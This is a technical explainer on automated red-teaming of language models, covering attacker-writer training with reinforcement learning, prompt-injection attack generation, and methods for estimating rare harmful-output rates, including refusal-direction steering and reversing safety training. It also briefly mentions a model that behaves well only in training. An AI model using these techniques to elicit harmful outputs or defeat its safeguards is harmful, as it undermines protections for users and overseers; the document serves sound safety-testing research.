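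The errors were also more varied than those from the original benchmarks. Huang and colleagues grouped them by topic and type of mistake, and found 19 groups for Llama-3.1-8B and ten for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with four from the benchmarks for each model. They added a description of each mistake to the embeddings because embeddings of the questions alone tended to group the errors by topic.

The tree's contribution is less clear. On Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM's questions caused errors 71 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 67 percent for AutoDetect, an earlier method using the same question writer. But the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they check the reference answers. The share of tests spent on new topics ranged from 27 to 82 percent and had no consistent relationship with the error rate. Huang and colleagues take this as support for letting the program adapt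 that share, but the same result could occur if the share mattered little.

They also prove that if every nearby question fails with probability of at least p, testing n variations of a failing question will reveal another failure with probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, 20 variations give an 88 percent chance of another failure. If the original failure depended on its exact wording, p could be close to zero and the guarantee would be weak.

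### More prompts or more answers

A tester who samples answers at random has to decide how many to read before moving on to another prompt. Suppose that obtaining a new prompt costs as much as c answers, and that the tester reads k answers to each. A budget worth B answers then pays for about m = B/(c + k) prompts. With independent draws, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (E[(1 − p(x))ᵏ])ᵐ,

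where p(x) is the elicitation probability. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, the others never do, and the budget is worth 1,000 answers:

| Answers per prompt | Chance of a failure if prompts are free | Chance of a failure if each prompt costs nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 48% | 29% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |

If new prompts take no effort to produce, reading one answer to each is best, as it is for estimating the overall failure rate. If producing each prompt takes as much effort as reading nine answers, reading one answer to each of 100 prompts will probably miss the failures of those that can fail. Reading ten answers to each of 52 prompts takes about the same total effort and nearly triples the chance of finding a failure.

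Finding each new prompt through a long search takes a lot of computation. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers during such searches uncovers harmful outputs more often and with less computation than devoting almost all the effort to improving the prompt. The quality of the prompts matters too, and Jones and colleagues (2025) consider whether to generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a model that costs ten to 100 times as much.

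The tester can do better still by using the first answer to each prompt to decide which prompts to try again. In the example where each new prompt uses as much of the budget as nine answers, suppose the tester reads one answer to each prompt, then 20 more to each prompt in the tenth with the highest severity scores. The budget covers about 83 prompts. If that tenth always includes the prompts that can fail, the chance of finding a failure rises from 29 to 52 percent. If it never includes them, the chance falls to 8 percent, slightly worse than reading only one answer to each prompt.

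## Training a model to write test prompts

Most of the searches described so far pick prompts from a pool or change earlier ones. A tester can also have a second language model, the writer, produce new prompts. The writer assigns almost all its probability to readable text, so the tester can sample from it instead of searching all 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. An instruction or further training can shift that probability towards a particular topic or kind of failure.

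Training a writer also gets around the lack of a slope in text. Prompts are discrete, but the writer's weights are continuous numbers, and the probability π(x) that it writes prompt x changes smoothly with them. If R is the reward that the judge gives the target's answer, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the weights is

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log π(x)].

The program estimates the right-hand side by sampling prompts and scoring the answers, then adjusts the prompt-writing model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the target or the judge, so black-box access to the target is enough.

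### Four ways to produce failing prompts

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared four methods of writing test prompts with a language model. They tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, and also used Gopher to write the prompts.

- **Zero-shot generation:** The writer continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 got offensive replies.
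- **Few-shot generation:** The program added five of these questions to the list as examples. It picked them with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.
- **Supervised learning:** The researchers trained the writer on 90 percent of the failing questions. They went through the data only once, to preserve variety.
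- **Reinforcement learning:** They trained the supervised writer further, with a higher reward for more offensive replies. A penalty with weight α discouraged it from moving far from its starting distribution.

The table compares 2,598 questions from each method with the same number written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. Self-BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much wording the questions share, so a lower score means more variety.

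| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, reinforcement learning found more than 11 times as many failures per question as zero-shot generation, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most of the extra failures repeated one finding, that the chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible.

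Self-BLEU doesn't measure every drawback of a higher success rate. In a test with a smaller writer, Perez and colleagues made few-shot generation favour the worst examples more strongly. The share of offensive replies rose from 4.3 percent with zero-shot generation to 13.4 percent, and Self-BLEU hardly changed. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8 to 36.1 percent, so many of the failures were less surprising.

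These results are mainly of historical interest, because the chatbot was much easier to provoke than current models.

### When every prompt gets the same reward

Reinforcement learning works poorly when successful prompts are rare. Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the writer produces a group of prompts for the same goal and the program compares their rewards. Prompt i receives the advantage

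Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes prompts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If exactly one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for the prompt-writing model.

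With a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance that a group of 16 contains no success is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98 percent. The last column of the table gives the average number of successes in 96 groups, which is how many groups Tava (2026) generated before each update in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Average successes in 96 groups |
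|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 44% | 77 |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% | 0.0015 |

Tava's program skipped an update if fewer than four groups had mixed results, and stopped the run after six skips in a row. If every goal had a success rate of one in 1,000, the program would skip about 93 percent of updates and have a two-in-three chance of stopping before the writer learned anything.

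In the actual runs, about 4 percent of prompts succeeded at the start, and 39 percent of groups had mixed results. The share of mixed groups rose to 89 percent as the writer improved. Training therefore produces more usable signal as it progresses, and the hard part is getting the first successes.

### Getting the first successes

A graded reward can distinguish between unsuccessful prompts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it met the harmful goal and how harmful and detailed it was. They also scored each prompt for coherence, relevance to the goal and use of the assigned strategy. The prompt score can vary within a group of 16 even if the target refuses every prompt, but a prompt can score well and still be far from getting a harmful answer.

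GRPO can also magnify errors in a graded score, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers score 0.01 and one scores 0.02, that one gets an advantage of about 3.87, the same as a real success would get among 15 refusals. The writer then learns from a difference that may be only noise in the judge's scores.

Extra reward levels don't help a prompt-writing model learn which failed attacks came closest to succeeding if those levels measure something else, such as formatting. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of −0.2 for badly formatted output, 0 for a well-formatted attack that failed and 1 for a successful attack. These rewards teach the model the format, but every well-formatted failure gets the same score.

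Another remedy is to begin with an easier target. If one prompt in 20 succeeds against a weaker model, 56 percent of groups contain a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues made the task harder in stages, from single prompts to conversations and then to a target that was itself being trained to resist. They also describe RL-Hammer, an earlier method that gives the writer partial rewards based on several target models. But a writer trained on an easy target may learn to exploit weaknesses that the real target doesn't have. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained only the writer, training against a relatively strong target produced attacks that were more effective and worked better on unfamiliar models.

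Testers can also start from known failures. Perez and colleagues trained the prompt-writing model on about 16,600 questions that had made the chatbot fail, then applied reinforcement learning. They had that many because the chatbot failed on one question in 27. If it had failed on one in a million, a set of 500,000 questions would have had a 61 percent chance of producing no failures. Few-shot generation depends less on known failures because it can use near misses as examples.

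### Why a trained writer repeats itself

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the prompt-writing model repeats itself. Maximising the average reward favours repeating the same effective prompts, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to try new ones. If one prompt succeeds slightly more often than all others, the model gets the highest average reward by writing only that prompt.

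A penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the writer before training, limits this. Its usual form is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distribution with the highest average reward after the penalty is

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where R(x) is the average reward for prompt x. With a yes-or-no judge, R(x) is the elicitation probability p(x). If β is 0.05, a prompt that succeeds 90 percent of the time gains a factor of about 7 over one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. If β is 0.01, the factor is about 22,000.

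Even when two prompts work equally well, the formula gives a higher probability to the one the reference model already writes more often. Suppose the reference model writes about a common weakness once in 100 prompts and a rare one once in a million, and that prompts about either always produce harmful answers. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the common weakness stays 10,000 times as frequent. With a weak penalty, nearly all prompts would concern the common weakness, and about one in 10,000 would concern the rare one. That is 100 times as often as before training, but a tester who reads 1,000 prompts would still probably miss it. Actual training may do worse, because the writer might never produce the rare prompt and so never get a reward for it.

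Raising β keeps more variety, but Hong and colleagues found that it greatly reduced effectiveness. A higher β keeps the writer closer to a reference model that may be poor at finding failures.

### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues instead reward the writer for prompts that differ from earlier ones. This approach, called curiosity-driven exploration, maximises

E[R(y) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)].

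The first term is the reward for the target's answer y, and the second is the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger for less probable prompts and so makes the writer more random. B₁ falls as a prompt shares more wording with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The weights λ set how much each bonus counts.

For example, suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for its answer and has an average similarity of 0.8 to earlier prompts, while another scores 0.7 and has a similarity of 0.2. If the program subtracts half the similarity, their totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second prompt ranks higher. As the writer produces more prompts like the second one, their similarity to earlier prompts rises and their totals fall. If the weight on similarity is too high, novelty can count for more than harmfulness. If the program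 subtracted twice the similarity, the totals would be −0.7 and 0.3, and a completely new prompt with a harmless answer would rank above the first prompt with a total of 0.

In their first experiment, Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 with 137 million parameters as both writer and target. The writer added a few words to the beginning of a film review to make the target continue it with toxic text. Over three runs, the curiosity method produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. On models trained to follow instructions, such as Dolly-7B, it also produced more toxic answers. Rewarding variety in the target's answers was less effective, because the writer could reuse prompts that already produced varied answers.

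The diversity scores in these experiments measured shared wording and distance between embeddings, the same kinds of similarity that the training penalised. Higher scores therefore show that the bonuses worked as designed, but not that the prompts exposed more distinct weaknesses. The bonus can also lose its effect over time. *DiveR-CT* reports that when the reward depends on similarity to the whole history of earlier prompts, novelty stops increasing as that history grows.

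### Evidence from 2026

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write prompts that attack other models for many goals, then also tested it on goals it had not seen in training. Training raised its success rate from 34 to 85 percent on familiar goals, but only from 21 to 29 percent on unfamiliar ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because a language model judged success on the familiar goals and mostly rule-based programs judged it on the others. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the model was becoming too specialised.

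Training alone did not make the attacks more diverse. Successful attacks from the untrained writer were, on average, slightly more varied than those from the best trained writers. Among the trained writers, though, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor writers.

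Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tended to reduce the variety of attacks, and two recently proposed fixes did not solve the problem. Tava measured this reduction in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter writer. Diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same goal, divided by that distance before training. After 24 updates to the writer, diversity had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent.

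In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting value before falling, so a check early in training could have missed the decline. Attacks also grew longer, which tends to bring embeddings closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity was somewhat higher, at about 0.7. The study used only 26 goals for these measurements, and Tava decided to end training after seeing interim results, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

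In these runs, the target was also training to refuse the attacks, which might have left the writer with fewer options. To check this, Tava (2026) ran the experiment with a learning target, a fixed target, and a learning target paired with a writer that learned at half speed (*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*).

| | Learning target | Fixed target | Learning target, slower writer |
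|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Training attacks with the most common opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The middle column matches the situation of a tester checking a finished model, and diversity fell earliest there. Each condition had only one run, so the differences in timing could be due to chance. But diversity did fall with a fixed target, so narrowing doesn't require the target to adapt.

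Tava traces the narrowing to the way training favours successful attacks. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks, so each update pushed the writer towards a narrower set. Updates within a run are not independent, however. A small advantage was enough for one pattern to take over. Late in training with the fixed target, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the rest, which the writer had largely stopped producing.

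After training, the embeddings of attacks for the same goal were closer together, but the attacks still shared few three-word sequences, about as few as before. A tester who counted shared phrases would have concluded that the attacks were as varied as they had been before training.

### Rewording the same strategy

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIPETTE* that embeddings have a similar weakness, because they also reflect the surface features of a text. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. Two existing methods for training writers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, include measures to encourage variety, but the writers could satisfy them by changing the wording or letter case, or by adding irrelevant text, while still relying on a few ways of misleading the agent.

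To detect this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed these descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. Another language model then rated how fully the dictionary explained a new attack, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1. Their method, PIPETTE, uses this explainability score ES in an extra reward:

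reward for coverage = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded attack with an ES of 0.95 earns only 0.05, while a successful attack with an ES of 0.1 earns 0.9. Multiplying by success prevents the writer from earning the reward with strange text that doesn't work. The program regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps old strategies in it, so the writer can't earn the reward by returning to them.

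He and colleagues then tested how well the strategies each method found explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The comparison may favour PIPETTE, since its training used the same kind of score, and all the test attacks came from one earlier method.

More successful attacks also did not reliably make better training material for defence. With Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 percent of training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. Then He and colleagues used two procedures to train both targets to resist each method's attacks, and tested the trained targets with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks. In three of the four comparisons, the target trained on PISmith's attacks did worse against the most effective new attack. The largest gap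 was 19 tasks against 11, but the other three were only one or two tasks, so these results are weak evidence that PISmith's attacks were worse for training.

Like other rewards that depend on success, a coverage reward can't guide the prompt writer to its first success, which is a problem when harmful outputs are rare. If every attack in a group fails, each one gets a coverage reward of zero, however original it is. The reward can spread the search across several strategies once some of them work.

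## Estimating small probabilities by reweighted sampling

A model trained to write prompts that make the target model fail causes more failures than the prompt distribution does, so the failure rate on its prompts overstates the rate on that distribution. If testers know how much more often the trained model produces each prompt than the distribution does, they can correct for the difference. Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. It also works when testers sample answers from a model that gives harmful ones more often than the target does.

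### Weighting each failure

For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal distribution produces it. With h(y) equal to 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, the probability of a harmful answer is

P = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · h(y).

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n answers from q and compute

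P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

If the proposal makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as the target does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose the target gives harmful answer A once in a million samples and harmful answer B nine times in a million, so P is one in 100,000. The table compares two proposals, each with 1,000 samples.

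| | Balanced proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 5% | 49.99% |
| Probability of B | 45% | 0.01% |
| Weight of each A | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| Weight of each B | 0.00002 | 0.09 |
| Average number of failures | 500 | 500 |
| Relative error of the estimate | 3% | 285% |

About 500 of 1,000 answers sampled from the balanced proposal are failures, each with a weight of 0.00002, so the estimated failure probability is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need 100 million answers to be as precise.

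The lopsided proposal produces failures just as often, but 90 percent of the time its sample contains no B, and the estimate is about one in a million, ten times too low. If one B appears, the estimate jumps to about 91 in a million, nine times too high. The average over many repetitions is right, but no single estimate is likely to be close. When B is missing, nothing in the sample shows that the estimate is wrong, because the sample contains 500 failures with equal weights. Direct sampling with 1,000 answers would find no failures 99 percent of the time, but it would at least be obvious that the sample is too small.

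The ideal proposal produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target:

q*(y) = p(y) h(y)/P.

Every weight then equals P, so a single sample gives the exact answer. But the formula contains P, the number the tester is trying to find. The tester could sample from q* by generating answers from the target and keeping only the harmful ones, but each sample would take 1/P attempts, as many as direct sampling. Building an answer token by token would require knowing the probability at every step that the answer will end up harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that before the first token this probability is P itself, and that computing it exactly for ten-token answers from GPT-2 means summing over about 10⁴⁷ sequences.

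They also split the squared relative error of an estimate into two parts:

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, and χ² measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the target's. In the lopsided example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 8,100. If all of the proposal's answers were failures, with the same mix of A and B, the total would only halve.

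Long answers tend to have more uneven weights, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] · [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] · …

Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10 percent on each token. About e^(0.01L) weighted answers of L tokens each then provide as much information as one answer would if all weights were equal. That is 1.1 answers for 10 tokens, 2.7 for 100 and about 22,000 for 1,000.

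### When failures depend on the prompt

Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate the share of prompts that make a model fail. They tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable next token was a chosen target token.

The prompts came from eight artificial distributions: hexadecimal strings, capitalised words run together as in Python names, Python code starting with "if", Python code ending in a colon, shouted text in capitals, English words, Spanish words, and a pattern beginning "A for American R for Return". Each prompt had 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

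To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Even in this sample, a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of about 50 percent.

Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that budget, direct sampling would produce a one-in-100,000 token at least once in about half of all attempts, and a one-in-a-billion token in about one attempt in 15,000.

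Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each token independently, but favours tokens that raise the target token's logit. At position i, it draws token v with probability

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where pᵢ(v) is the token's original probability and sᵢ(v) is its average effect on the target's logit, estimated from gradients. The temperature T controls how far q moves from p. At T = 1, a token whose score is 2 higher than another's becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to it. The scores are themselves averages over prompts from q, so the program starts with the original distribution, computes scores from a batch of 256 prompts, updates q and repeats. After 256 batches, it averages their importance-sampling estimates.

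ITGIS cannot favour particular combinations of tokens. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it scores the whole prompt:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target token's logit after prompt x. The program cannot draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk from prompt to prompt:

1. Pick a random position in the current prompt x.
2. Use the gradient to propose a replacement token there, giving a new prompt x′.
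3. Compute r = [q(x′) φ(x | x′)]/[q(x) φ(x′ | x)], where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
4. Move to x′ if r is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability r.

The unknown constant in q cancels out of r. After enough steps, the walk visits prompts about as often as q would produce them. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048. MHIS made about 1.5 times as many model calls as ITGIS, including the calls for the discarded steps.

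### Estimating without an example of the failure

ITGIS and MHIS both estimate the probability as zero if they find no failing prompt. Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need a failing prompt because it works from the model's activations on ordinary prompts.

Their simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target token's logit falls short of the highest logit on each prompt. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, for example, the fitted curve gives a probability of about one in 3.5 million that it closes, even if it never closed in the sample. (In the experiments, they used a slightly different formula with parameters fitted to the data.)

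For each prompt, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the list of activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits this list into a part *a*, which lies along a chosen direction, and a remainder *b*, which is uncorrelated with *a*. It then assumes that *a* and *b* are independent and combines every *a* with every *b*, so 65,536 real prompts give about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimated probability is the share of these sets that would produce the target token. Sorting the values lets the program calculate this share without checking every pair.

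QLD works best when a and b contribute equally to the failure. In an idealised case with a failure rate of one in 100 million, it would need about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the failure depends on a alone, combining the parts gives no advantage over direct sampling.

Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same estimate for every target token. Direct sampling could do only about as well as this with the same budget.

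| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, but it was still imprecise. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Testers might also do worse in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens, and a tester wouldn't have those probabilities.

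MHIS clearly outperformed ITGIS only on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. The difference was greatest for the "A for American" pattern, where MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS had a loss of 2.30. ITGIS did better on Spanish words.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that more advanced sampling methods might have done better. Wu and Hilton did not try them because they are more interested in activation extrapolation. One reason is that finding a failing prompt may be infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled code with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a chosen value, but treating the output as random immediately gives an estimated probability of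 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The other reason to estimate small probabilities is that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means training on failing prompts, as adversarial training already does. Activation extrapolation could in principle make failures less likely even when nobody has found a prompt that causes them. ARC is particularly concerned about a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training.

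Choosing the right assumption is difficult. Treating a hash as random is reasonable because cryptographers designed it to look random. But a model's activations on ordinary prompts might show no sign of a hidden trigger, and extrapolating from them could then give a badly wrong estimate. QLD's assumption of independence already caused errors in these small models. Its estimates improved with many more samples, but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling.

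The experiment was also much simpler than safety testing. Each failure was a single token, which a filter could block, and the prompts were made of independent tokens, unlike real prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest using a language model as the prompt distribution. A second model trained to write prompts could then serve as the proposal, because both models assign a probability to any prompt and the tester can compute the weight from those two probabilities. Nobody knows the exact probability of each prompt from real users, so the tester would need a model that approximates it.

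### Steering the model towards harmful answers

When the prompt is fixed and failures depend on chance, the proposal can be an altered copy of the target model. Angell and colleagues make one by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it writes. They average the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and take the difference, which gives a refusal direction r of length 1. They compute this at several points in the model and keep the direction whose removal best stops refusals without much changing the answers to harmless requests. The program then replaces each activation vector a with

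a − λ(r · a)r,

which removes a fraction λ of the part that points along r.

A higher λ produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the steered model less like the target, so the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. One is to mix the models' probabilities at each token:

q_mix = (1 − α)q + αp.

Since q_mix is never less than αp, each token's ratio is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1 the limit is 10 per token, though ten tokens at the limit would still give a weight of 10 billion. The other way is to sample the first few tokens from the steered model and the rest from the target. After the switch, each token's two probabilities are identical, so only the opening affects the weight. This can work well because an answer that begins by complying often continues to comply.

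They choose λ, α and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. The program generates answers with many random settings, and the judge marks the harmful ones. It then picks the settings φ that maximise

(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log q_φ(yᵢ),

where k is the number of answers and w corrects for the settings that produced each one. This favours settings that give high probability to the harmful answers found, especially those that the target is most likely to give. On average, maximising this sum brings q_φ as close as the available settings allow to the ideal proposal q*, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings for each target model on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests, then used them for all of the requests.

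Most estimates from 1,000 weighted answers agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at any sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer of the two behaviors.

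This check covers only probabilities that 10,000 direct samples can measure, and it leaves out requests for which those samples contained no failure. Some published estimates are far smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is five in a trillion. That could be much too low if the steered model rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 gives.

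Steering requires white-box access, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. In a conversation, the weight would be the product of the ratios from every turn, so it would probably vary more.

The estimate also includes the judge's false alarms, which can hide a much rarer true failure, and more samples won't remove them.

### Changing the weights or reversing safety training

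The cross-entropy method can't tune the proposal unless some of the first answers are harmful, and when failures are very rare, even a steered model may not produce any. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that trains the proposal without examples of the failure. In October, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) used the developer's safety training to find the direction in which failures become common.

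| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Reichherzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method alters | Activations | Weights | Token probabilities |
| What the tester needs | Examples of the behaviour and some harmful answers for tuning | A graded score that rises as the failure becomes more likely | The model before and after fine-tuning |
| Failures tested | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts | Chosen words, a profanity score | Insecure code |
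| Lowest probability checked | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a billion | A few in 100,000 |

The method of Yang and colleagues, iterative unalignment, trains a small add-on to the model's weights. At each step, the current proposal writes a batch of answers, and the program adjusts the add-on to increase the average of

S(y) − λR(y).

The surrogate S is a score computed from the proposal's token probabilities, so it can improve gradually before any failure appears. R adds up how far those probabilities have moved from the target's at each token, and it discourages the proposal from producing only a few easy failures. The program raises λ when the weights in the batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are even enough.

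The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, S could reward just the delete command. Some of the resulting answers would not be failures, but the judge would score them zero. A surrogate that leaves out one way of failing is more dangerous, because the proposal may then almost never produce that kind of failure, and the weights in the sample would not reveal the gap.

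To check very small probabilities, Yang and colleagues mostly tested whether a chosen token appears in an answer. They could calculate the true probability efficiently from ordinary answers. At each step of an answer, they added the model's probability of producing the token next, and they stopped if the token appeared. The average of these sums is exactly the probability that the token appears at least once, and even answers without the token contribute to it.

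For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token answers from GPT-2, reweighted sampling needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including the 38,400 answers used to train each proposal, reweighted sampling reduced total computation by a factor of about 950.

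The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in a set order, with a probability of about one in 800,000, the method used about 1/35 as much computation as direct sampling. For a sequence with a probability of about one in 400, it used 59 times as much, because direct sampling could find it easily.

These tests used an unusually good surrogate, the log-probability of the same tokens that defined the event. Harmful advice has no such obvious score, and in preliminary experiments the errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

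ALE does not need a surrogate. Let p_M be the probabilities of the model before fine-tuning and p_N those afterwards. For each possible next token u, ALE uses

p_α(u) ∝ p_M(u) · (p_M(u)/p_N(u))^α.

An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and an α of 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values continue past the earlier model, away from the fine-tuned one. Suppose a choice between two tokens decides whether the answer is harmful, and fine-tuning cut the probability of the harmful token from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. At α = 1 its probability rises to about 9 percent, and at α = 2 to about 51 percent.

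The program samples 128 answers at each of several values of α and measures how far the probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. This scan requires no judge. It is used to choose a value α* at which failures should be common but the logarithm of the failure rate should still rise in roughly a straight line. The judge then checks 1,024 new answers at α*. To find the slope s of the line, the program calculates how quickly the log-probability of each failing answer changes with α and averages the results. The estimated failure rate at another value β is

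P̂(β) = P̂(α*) · exp((β − α*)s).

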